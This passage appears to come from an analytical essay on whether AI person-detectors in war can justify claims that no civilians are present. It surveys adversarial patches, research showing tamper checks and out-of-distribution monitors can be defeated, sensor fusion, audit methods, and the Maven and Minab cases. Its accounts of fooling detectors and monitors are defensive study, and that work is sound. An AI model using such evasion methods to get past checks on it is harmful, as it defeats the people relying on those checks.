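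Complete products can be harder to fool than the models inside them. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested commercial systems in cars. Known attacks worked every time against some functions, but the overall success rate was much lower than academic results suggested, probably because many commercial systems store the location of a sign once they recognize it. Hiding the sign for a few frames then has little effect if the system has already recognized it. If software stored people's locations in the same way, someone hiding would have to avoid detection in every frame.

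### Can the system notice that someone is deceiving it?

If a detector can be fooled, a second program might recognise the deception and warn the operator. Most work on this concerns adversarial examples, which are pictures with pixel changes too small for people to notice that make a classifier give the wrong label. A program that tries to recognise these pictures can be called a tamper check, to distinguish it from an object detector.

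Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten tamper checks from seven papers and defeated all of them. Six worked much less well than their designers believed, even when the attacker did not know that a check was in use. Against an attacker who did know, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. One check had caught 98.5% of altered pictures of handwritten digits, but once the attacker took it into account, every attack succeeded with changes only about 10% larger. Carlini and Wagner criticized the designers for showing that their checks caught particular attacks and concluding that they would catch others. This criticism applies generally, although the experiments used small images of digits and everyday objects.

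Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a reason to expect such failures. Suppose a tamper check works against all changes up to size ε. It accepts the original picture x and labels it correctly, and for every altered version within ε of x it either gives the right label or rejects the picture. Anyone with this check can then construct a classifier that never rejects and still gives the right label for all changes up to ε/2:

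1. Run the check on the altered picture x̂. If the check accepts it, use that label.
2. If the check rejects it, search all pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the check accepts, and use the label of that one.

The search always succeeds, because the original x lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the check accepts it. The search may find some other picture x′ first, but that one has the right label too, because it cannot be far from the original:

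d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

Here d is the distance between two pictures. Error-correcting codes work on the same principle, in that a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

Step 2 is the weak point because searching all the nearby pictures with a neural network would take an impossible amount of computation, so nobody can use this classifier in practice. A good tamper check could therefore exist even if good practical classifiers did not. Tramèr replies that the construction needs no additional training data, and that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. Tramèr bases this argument on experience and does not present it as a proof.

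The result is useful for judging designers' claims. Of 14 published tamper checks, 12 implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One supposedly handled 75% of pictures correctly at a distance where, by this reasoning, the best existing classifier would manage 30%. Either this check was an unreported breakthrough, or the attacks used to test it were too weak.

Tramèr's proof does not extend to patches because it relies on distances adding up. A patch is usually measured by the number of adjoining pixels it covers, which does not behave like a distance. For example, two small patches in opposite corners of a picture do not make one patch of twice the size. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a reliable warning is possible for printed patterns, nets and clothing.

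### OOD scores under attack

The scores that flag unfamiliar inputs have the same weakness. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) objects that their designers neglect deliberate attacks, and recent tests show how much this matters. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, altered unfamiliar images so that they would pass as familiar. They changed each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. These are the AUROCs for a CIFAR-10 classifier, averaged over six collections of unfamiliar images:

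| Largest change per colour value | Seven existing scores | Best score with the new defence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 0.53 to 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 4 steps | 0.23 to 0.48 | 0.75 |
| 8 steps | 0.03 to 0.20 | 0.59 |

At 0.03, the altered strange images nearly always looked more familiar than the real familiar ones. The opposite attack, making familiar images look strange, also worked and could overwhelm an operator with false warnings.

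The new defence adds random noise to 25 copies of each image, takes the median score, and gives extra credit if the copies' scores agree. It improved the results considerably, but 0.59 is little better than guessing, and on CIFAR-100 the best result under the strongest attack was 0.45. Even these figures may overstate how well the defence works, because Stoica and colleagues aimed their attacks at the underlying score, and Carlini and Wagner's results suggest that attacking the whole defence would be more effective.

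Training can help more than a correction added afterwards. *RODEO* (2025) trains a model on difficult outliers and on attacks. In one set of tests, its performance averaged 83.7% on unaltered inputs and 63.5% under attack, while another method's fell from 86.5% to 0.3%. *HALO* (2025) argues that making only the classifier robust is not enough, and that training must include attacks on both familiar inputs and outliers.

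These experiments show that a score which works on accidental changes may fail on deliberate ones, but they involve editing the drone's pictures, which an ordinary person hiding in a courtyard cannot do. That person can evade the score more easily by hiding under a tarpaulin, because the drone then records a normal picture of a tarpaulin, with nothing unfamiliar to flag. The learning guarantees that hold even when an adversary picks the inputs do not help here either, since they cover only what is visible.

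### What defenders can do

Defenders have made progress against printed patterns. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, the three best defences raised average precision for detecting people from 31% to about 76%, and training defences on a wider range of patterns added another 15 points on average. Natural-looking patterns got past most of the defences but reduced detection less, so someone hiding has to choose between a stronger pattern and a less conspicuous one. Without any defence, average precision was 71% to 73% for two natural-looking patterns and 34% to 44% for three more conspicuous ones.

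Attackers who knew how the defences worked could still get around several of them. PAD, one defence that stayed fairly robust, took about half a minute per image. In real scenes it also tended to mistake people for patches and remove them from the image, which is the worst error for a system that has to detect whether anyone is there.

Certified defences come with a proof. ObjectSeeker, one of the best known, covers different parts of the picture in turn. At some point it covers the whole patch, and an ordinary detector can then find the object from what remains. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that ObjectSeeker lowers performance on normal pictures by only about 1% and can prove for particular objects that no patch within stated limits will hide them. A related approach, in Zhou, Wei and colleagues' *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection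 for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), guarantees a warning whenever a patch causes a harmful error on an input the method could certify.

ObjectSeeker must be given in advance the number of patches there may be and their size, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of patches. Zheng and colleagues found that it scored about 70% in practice, against 86% for the best defences without a proof. No certificate of this kind can protect against a tarpaulin, because a mask large enough to remove the tarpaulin also removes the person.

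Adding a different kind of sensor looks more promising. In the example of the 20 settings, suppose a thermal camera also fails in one setting, but a different one. If the system reports anyone whom either camera finds, average detection rises only from 95% to 100%, while the informed hider's chance of being found rises from zero to 100%. A second sensor can therefore improve detection of hiders far more than it improves average recall. But if both cameras fail in the same setting, such as under a roof, the hider's chances do not change.

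How the system combines its sensors also matters. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) disturbed the inputs of five designs that merge camera and radar data. Merging alone did not make them robust, because they relied mainly on the camera. Disturbing the radar did less harm, partly for the same reason. The paper recommends that systems estimate how reliable each sensor is and check whether the sensors agree. But the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a single object that deceived a camera, laser scanner and radar at once. Such an object is much harder to make than a printed pattern, so extra sensors at least make hiding more difficult.

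### People who are not hiding from an algorithm

The roof that protects a family from shell fragments also blocks the camera's view of them, though they aren't trying to fool a detector and may not know that one exists. Suppose the weak setting in the example of the 20 settings is "under cover". If shelling drives 60% of people there, the detector misses that 60%, and the chance that someone is present after an empty output is 20%. That is closer to the 30% for an informed hider than to the 2% for people spread evenly across the settings. The calculation depends only on where people are, whatever their reasons for being there.

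People hang nets for shade, smoke drifts from burning buildings, and households turn off their lights because they fear an attack. Each of these makes the system less likely to detect people where and when they are most likely to be in danger.

Nearby armed forces make matters worse because they deliberately use some of the same materials. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 15 classes of military vehicle and tested it on real photographs of camouflaged ones. Its mean average precision, which counts a detection as correct only if the class is right and the box is well placed, fell from 86.6 to 56.8. Foliage lowered it to 54.1 and netting to 60.4. The vehicles were still clearly visible in most of the pictures, so the main difficulty was telling one type from another.

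The detector did worse on camouflaged vehicles partly because something covered them. Training it on pictures with black bars drawn across them, which look nothing like camouflage, raised its score on camouflaged vehicles to 62.6. Training it on pictures to which an image generator had added realistic camouflage raised the score to 69.9. If partial cover alone makes detection harder, a shade net over a market stall should cause some of the same errors as a military net over a howitzer. Stein and colleagues did not test this. Their pictures show military vehicles, mostly close up and from the ground, so the size of the effect for people seen from the air is unknown. Training a detector to recognise vehicles under nets also does not by itself teach it to recognise people under nets.

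Decoys cause harm less directly. A dummy vehicle causes a false detection, and an operator who keeps finding dummies has a reason to raise the detection threshold. As in Cassady's radar example, a higher threshold makes empty outputs less reliable. If the software applies one threshold to all classes, raising it because of dummy tanks will also discard more of the low-scoring boxes around real people.

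Unlike the hider in a search game, civilians do not respond to the searcher. A drone can take away an opponent's advantage by varying its route at random, but this does not help it find a family in a cellar, because every route passes above the same roof.

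## What would justify a machine's claim that no one is there?

When the drone's picture of the courtyard has no detection boxes, the operator might report "no civilians present". If the camera saw only 60% of the ground, the picture supports only the statement "no person detected in the 60% of the area observed". An officer who reads the first statement cannot tell that the camera never saw the ground under the awning.

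### What the claim has to contain

A justified claim of absence gives its reader enough to work out how likely it is that someone is there anyway. It therefore has to state:

- the area that the sensors observed, and when
- the detection probability, measured in conditions like those of the flight
- the prior, and where it comes from
- the conditions in which nobody has tested the system

For the courtyard, such a claim might read:

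> At 14:02 the camera observed 60% of the courtyard from 100 metres up, and the detector marked no one. In daylight tests at this height, it marked 90% of people in the open. About 30% of courtyards in this district are occupied in the afternoon. We have not tested the detector in smoke, at dusk or on people lying under blankets.

With the 5% false-alarm rate used earlier, these figures leave a 17% chance that someone is there. About 87% of that chance comes from ground the camera did not see, so a second look from another angle would help more than a better detector. The claim also goes out of date. If people come and go at the rates assumed earlier, the chance rises to 26% after ten minutes. Targeting practice accounts for this, at least on paper, as a description quoted in The Intercept (2026) calls for checks of civilian presence as near to real time as possible.

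A machine cannot get the prior from the picture, so someone has to supply it from a census, phone records or knowledge of the district. That estimate may be badly wrong if people have fled or returned. A claim that leaves out the prior can still be useful if it gives the detection probability, because readers can then apply their own prior.

The claim has to name the untested conditions because there is no figure for them. If smoke drifts across the courtyard, the 90% figure no longer applies, and there is no other figure to use instead.

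A detector trained to mark people does not identify which of them are civilians, because civilian status depends on what someone does and seldom on how they look from above. "No civilians present" is true if nobody is there, but also if everybody there is a fighter. Justifying the claim in the second case requires evidence about each person. Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.

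### Why misses stay out of the record

The detection probability is the hardest item to supply. Analysts tend to catch false alarms because they look at the box and see a bush. When the system misses a person, there is no box to check, so the miss is usually recorded only if somebody else reports the person.

Suppose 100 people are in view during a week of flights, and the detector marks 60 of them. Local people later report five of the other 40. The unit's log now contains 65 people, of whom the detector found 60, so its recall appears to be 92% when it is actually 60%. A conformal guarantee calibrated on that log would inherit the error, since it limits misses only among labelled people.

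*When Sensors Fail* (Huang and Chang, 2026) studies a similar gap in records from traffic and air-quality sensors. The paper's software forecasts each reading as a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. When a sensor is down, there may be no true reading to compare with the forecast, so some forecasts are never scored.

Let v be the share of cases where the truth is known and c the success rate among them. The success rate in the remaining cases could be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall rate lies in this range:

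vc ≤ overall success rate ≤ vc + (1 − v)

In one set of traffic records, Huang and Chang had about 1.6 million forecasts for sensors that had been silent for more than 12 time steps. They could check only 7.6% of these against a true reading. The forecast range contained the true reading in 86% of the checked forecasts, so the rate for all 1.6 million is between 7% and 99%.

The same reasoning applies to empty pictures. Suppose people on the ground check 40% of the courtyards that a detector left unmarked (v = 0.4) and find that 95% of those were unoccupied (c = 0.95). Then between 38% and 98% of all the empty pictures were right. Huang and Chang stress that this range is not a confidence interval. Checking the same 40% more carefully would not narrow it.

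The bound requires a complete list of cases, including those nobody could check. Huang and Chang therefore keep every forecast in their ledger, and a drone unit would likewise have to log every empty picture. Even a complete log would not give the detection probability directly, because nobody knows how many people were missed in the unchecked courtyards.

An assumption about the unchecked cases narrows the range. If the unit checks 400 randomly chosen pictures labeled empty and finds that 380 labels are right, the unchecked pictures should be similar, and sampling error leaves a range of about 93% to 97%. But in a war, ground teams go where it is safe or where someone has complained, and these places may differ a lot from the rest.

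Averages can also hide the conditions that matter most. In one of Huang and Chang's air-quality records, the forecast ranges contained the true reading 92% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time after a long gap in the sensor's data. When they tried to draw firm statistical conclusions about such gaps, 26 of 30 audits were inconclusive and the other four had no scored forecasts at all. They treat these results as limits of the evidence, and do not count them as passes. An army that has no record of misses should treat its own log the same way. (US regulators did not settle for crash reports in the Tesla case either, and asked the company for counts of missed warnings.)

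### Planted people and second searches

Testers can supply the missing ground truth by planting targets themselves. Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags and records whether the screener notices. A drone unit could likewise place volunteers or heated dummies in courtyards without telling the people who run the detector.

The number of trials needed grows quickly with the detection probability to be shown and the range of conditions to be covered. If the detector finds all of 59 planted people, its detection probability is at least 95%, with 95% confidence. Showing that it is at least 99% takes 299 people and no misses. Each result covers only the conditions of the trial. Four levels of light, three heights and five kinds of cover make 60 combinations, which would take 3,540 trials at 59 each. Volunteers also have to sit, sleep and shelter where residents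 would, or the trial won't show how well the detector finds residents. The unit can't plant people in a town that the enemy holds, so it has to run its trials somewhere similar. The Air Force's recogniser shows how misleading results can be when the sensor and angle change.

A second search of the same place avoids some of these problems. Suppose the drone's detector finds 60 people and a team on foot finds 50, of whom 30 are the same people. The detector found 30 of the team's 50, so its detection probability is about 60%. This means about 60 / 0.6 = 100 people were there, including about 20 whom neither search found. Ecologists call this the Lincoln–Petersen method.

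The method works only if the two searches miss people independently. If another 50 people are in cellars that neither the drone nor the team can see into, the counts don't change and the estimate is still 100. The second search should therefore differ from the first as much as possible. A team that knocks on doors and asks who lives there adds far more than a second drone.

### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

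In medicine, one machine's claim of absence comes close to meeting these demands. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports chest X-rays as normal without a radiologist when it is highly confident that they are. It passes the rest to a radiologist. The system received European certification in 2022.

Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested the tool on X-rays of 1,529 adults. They used consecutive images from four Danish hospitals, so nobody could pick easy ones, and treated the labels of three chest specialists as the correct answers. The tool would have cleared as normal ten of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, and one of the 617 with a critical finding. The hospitals' own radiology reports had caught 72% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones.

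The tradeoff was that the tool recognised only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays (28%) as normal and sent every other X-ray to a radiologist.

Despite these results, about one in 13 of the X-rays that the tool would have cleared was abnormal (10 out of 130). Because 72% of these patients had abnormal X-rays, even a miss rate of 0.9% produced a noticeable share of wrong clearances. In a healthier population, the same tool would be wrong much less often when it cleared an X-ray.

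A follow-up study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), tested a different commercial tool on 1,961 patients. When set to catch 99.9% of the X-rays with notable findings, the tool could clear 24.5% of the unremarkable ones. When set to catch 98%, it could clear 52.7%. The researchers also set the tool to miss as many X-rays as the ordinary reports did, and had a specialist grade both sets of misses without knowing which came from the tool. The tool's misses were critical in 2.2% of the X-rays with notable findings, compared with 1.1% for the reports, so systems with equal miss rates can still differ in how much harm they do.

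Both studies looked back at old images, so the tools cleared no real patients in them. A tumour hidden behind the heart might also have escaped the specialists, and would then have counted as normal. But a hospital can find out about many such errors later. A drone unit in a war is worse placed on every point:

| Condition | Chest X-rays | A drone over a village at war |
|---|---|---|
| View of the whole area | The image shows nearly the whole chest, though the heart hides part of the lungs | Roofs, trees and smoke hide much of the ground |
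| Similarity to the tests | The same hospitals use the same machines and poses | Weather, terrain and behaviour change within days |
| A known prior | Past patients supply it | People flee, return and crowd into shelters |
| Checks on empty outputs | A second reader, a CT scan or a later illness can expose a miss | Few people can reach the site, and a strike destroys evidence |
| Doubtful cases | A radiologist reads them | An analyst may have seconds |
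| Hiding | Tumours do not react to the scanner | Fighters hide and civilians take cover |

Some of this is unavoidable, but armies can decide how hard to look for their own errors. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reports that the US defence secretary cut the military's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90% in early 2026, and reduced Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one. The commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) objects that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, commission an independent audit or give a public account after grave harm to civilians.

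### What Maven's accuracy figures measure

The Maven figures given earlier, about 60% correct overall and less than 30% in bad conditions, are too narrow to put straight into the absence formula. They come from a 2024 Bloomberg report, which The Kyiv Independent summarises more narrowly than Air Force Times does. According to The Kyiv Independent, soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, falling to 30% in snow. The "objects" in the later Air Force Times version were tanks, and the "adverse conditions" were snow.

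Neither version gives a detection probability for people. Identifying a tank may mean telling it from a lorry once someone has pointed it out, which is a different task from noticing a person unprompted. The summaries also omit the number of images and the false-alarm rate.

*Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, gives figures more relevant to people. Models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. "Success" is undefined here too. If it meant detection probability, the share of people missed would have risen from 30% to 70% with no change to the software. The review adds that Maven still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. These false detections give operators a reason to raise the threshold.

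Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of military targets because they are camouflaged. His estimate is more an impression than a measurement, but it fits the laboratory results on camouflaged vehicles.

The figures can improve quickly when people measure them in the field. In Maven's first field trial, in the Middle East in 2017, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time. After just over a week and a few updates, it reached about 80%, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes soldiers who noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm worse and worked with its developers to improve it. Their unit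 developed the system through regular exercises, some with live fire at practice targets. Exercises like these are a good place to test how many people the system misses, because the organisers know where everyone is.

### The Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Air Force Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, puts it at 168 at least. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November 2026, so much of what follows relies on officials who spoke anonymously.

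The site's history is the best-established part because others could check it. The school building was once inside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images shows that a wall separated the two at some point between 2013 and 2016. Reuters found that the school had its own website. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) lists a playground and sports markings among the signs of civilian use visible from above years before the attack.

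US records still listed the building as military. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays this from the Los Angeles Times. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. The images they used were reportedly seven years old.

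Accounts of AI's role have changed. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and blamed human error, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). By September, reports of the Pentagon's inquiry listed heavy reliance on AI alongside outdated intelligence and images. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude, the Anthropic language model that worked with Maven, does not directly create targets, while The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day. None of these accounts describes a detector that searched the school for people and found none, so Minab provides no evidence about detection probability.

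The case shows that a model's confidence in its label for an image doesn't measure whether the image is current. A model could label an old picture of the site "building" with 99% confidence and be right, but the score would be the same whether the picture was a day or seven years old, and whether or not an analyst had filed a note in another database. Better recognition might have helped, since some signs of a school were visible, but no score could have revealed that the record was out of date. Requiring the claim to state when the site was observed would have exposed the problem immediately.

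Software may have given such a warning. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency". If they are right, the system correctly reported its limits, but the report made no difference. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had held off for months on ordering the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike.

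### Should armies use AI to look for civilians?

Larry Lewis, who founded the Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence at CNA, a US research organisation, has long argued that AI could protect civilians whom people overlook. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski propose software that alerts operators when civilians enter an area. They also propose an alert for when a site has changed since the last estimate of likely harm, which could have helped at Minab.

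There is some evidence that machines detect people faster than human analysts do. *Point, click, destroy* describes how American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst spotted a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to notice him, but when the team later ran Maven on the same video, it took less than a second. The team tested only one clip, which they already knew contained a shepherd, so the result doesn't show how often Maven misses people. But people do overlook things on long video feeds, and a machine that doesn't tire could plausibly catch some of what they miss.

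Detecting more does not always protect people. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), describes the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle but had no means of identifying who was inside.

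The opposing worry is that when a system reports no one, people will assume no one is there. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Armed Conflict* (2019), accepts that such tools could help commanders protect civilians, but warns that relying on them too much could lead to worse decisions. Arthur Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, written for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, argues that war produces incomplete, poor and deliberately false data, so failures are certain to happen, although nobody can foresee each one. An empty output makes over-reliance especially likely because there is nothing on the screen to question.

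Minab is an example of this, though it involved a database, not a camera. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting. Palantir, which makes the system, responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. Anyone who thought Maven was checking the records would have been reassured when it raised no flag. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. That could catch the next mismatch between databases, but staff will need to know which mismatches it cannot catch.

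Faster targeting makes it harder to question a system when it doesn't report anyone present. According to GZERO Media (2026), language models raised the number of targets Maven can process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, and Manson warns that the ability to cross-check is eroding. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, note that one army corps used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that took 2,000 in 2003. If 20 people on duty around the clock reviewed 5,000 targets a day, each target would get less than six minutes of one person's time.

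The two positions are compatible, and which effect is larger depends on how the software changes the way analysts work. Suppose analysts working alone notice 80% of the civilians near a target, and software finds half of those they miss. Together they find 90%. If the analysts come to rely on the software and their own rate drops to 70%, the total is still 85%. At 60%, the total is 80%, the same as without the software, and below that civilians are worse off. An army can make a net benefit more likely by letting the software stop a strike but never approve one, and by marking unobserved ground on analysts' screens instead of leaving it blank.

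Lewis has moved closer to this view than the label "optimist" suggests. He told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that copies current practice can speed up such errors. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. He added that militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

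Public evidence cannot yet show whether Maven has, on balance, increased or reduced civilian harm. Shabibi found that civilian harm rose after Maven was introduced and found no evidence that the software reduced it. Maven may not have caused the rise, because the number of strikes and the rules for them could also have changed. The military has kept secret how many of its strikes used Maven's algorithms, so outsiders cannot compare those strikes with the rest.
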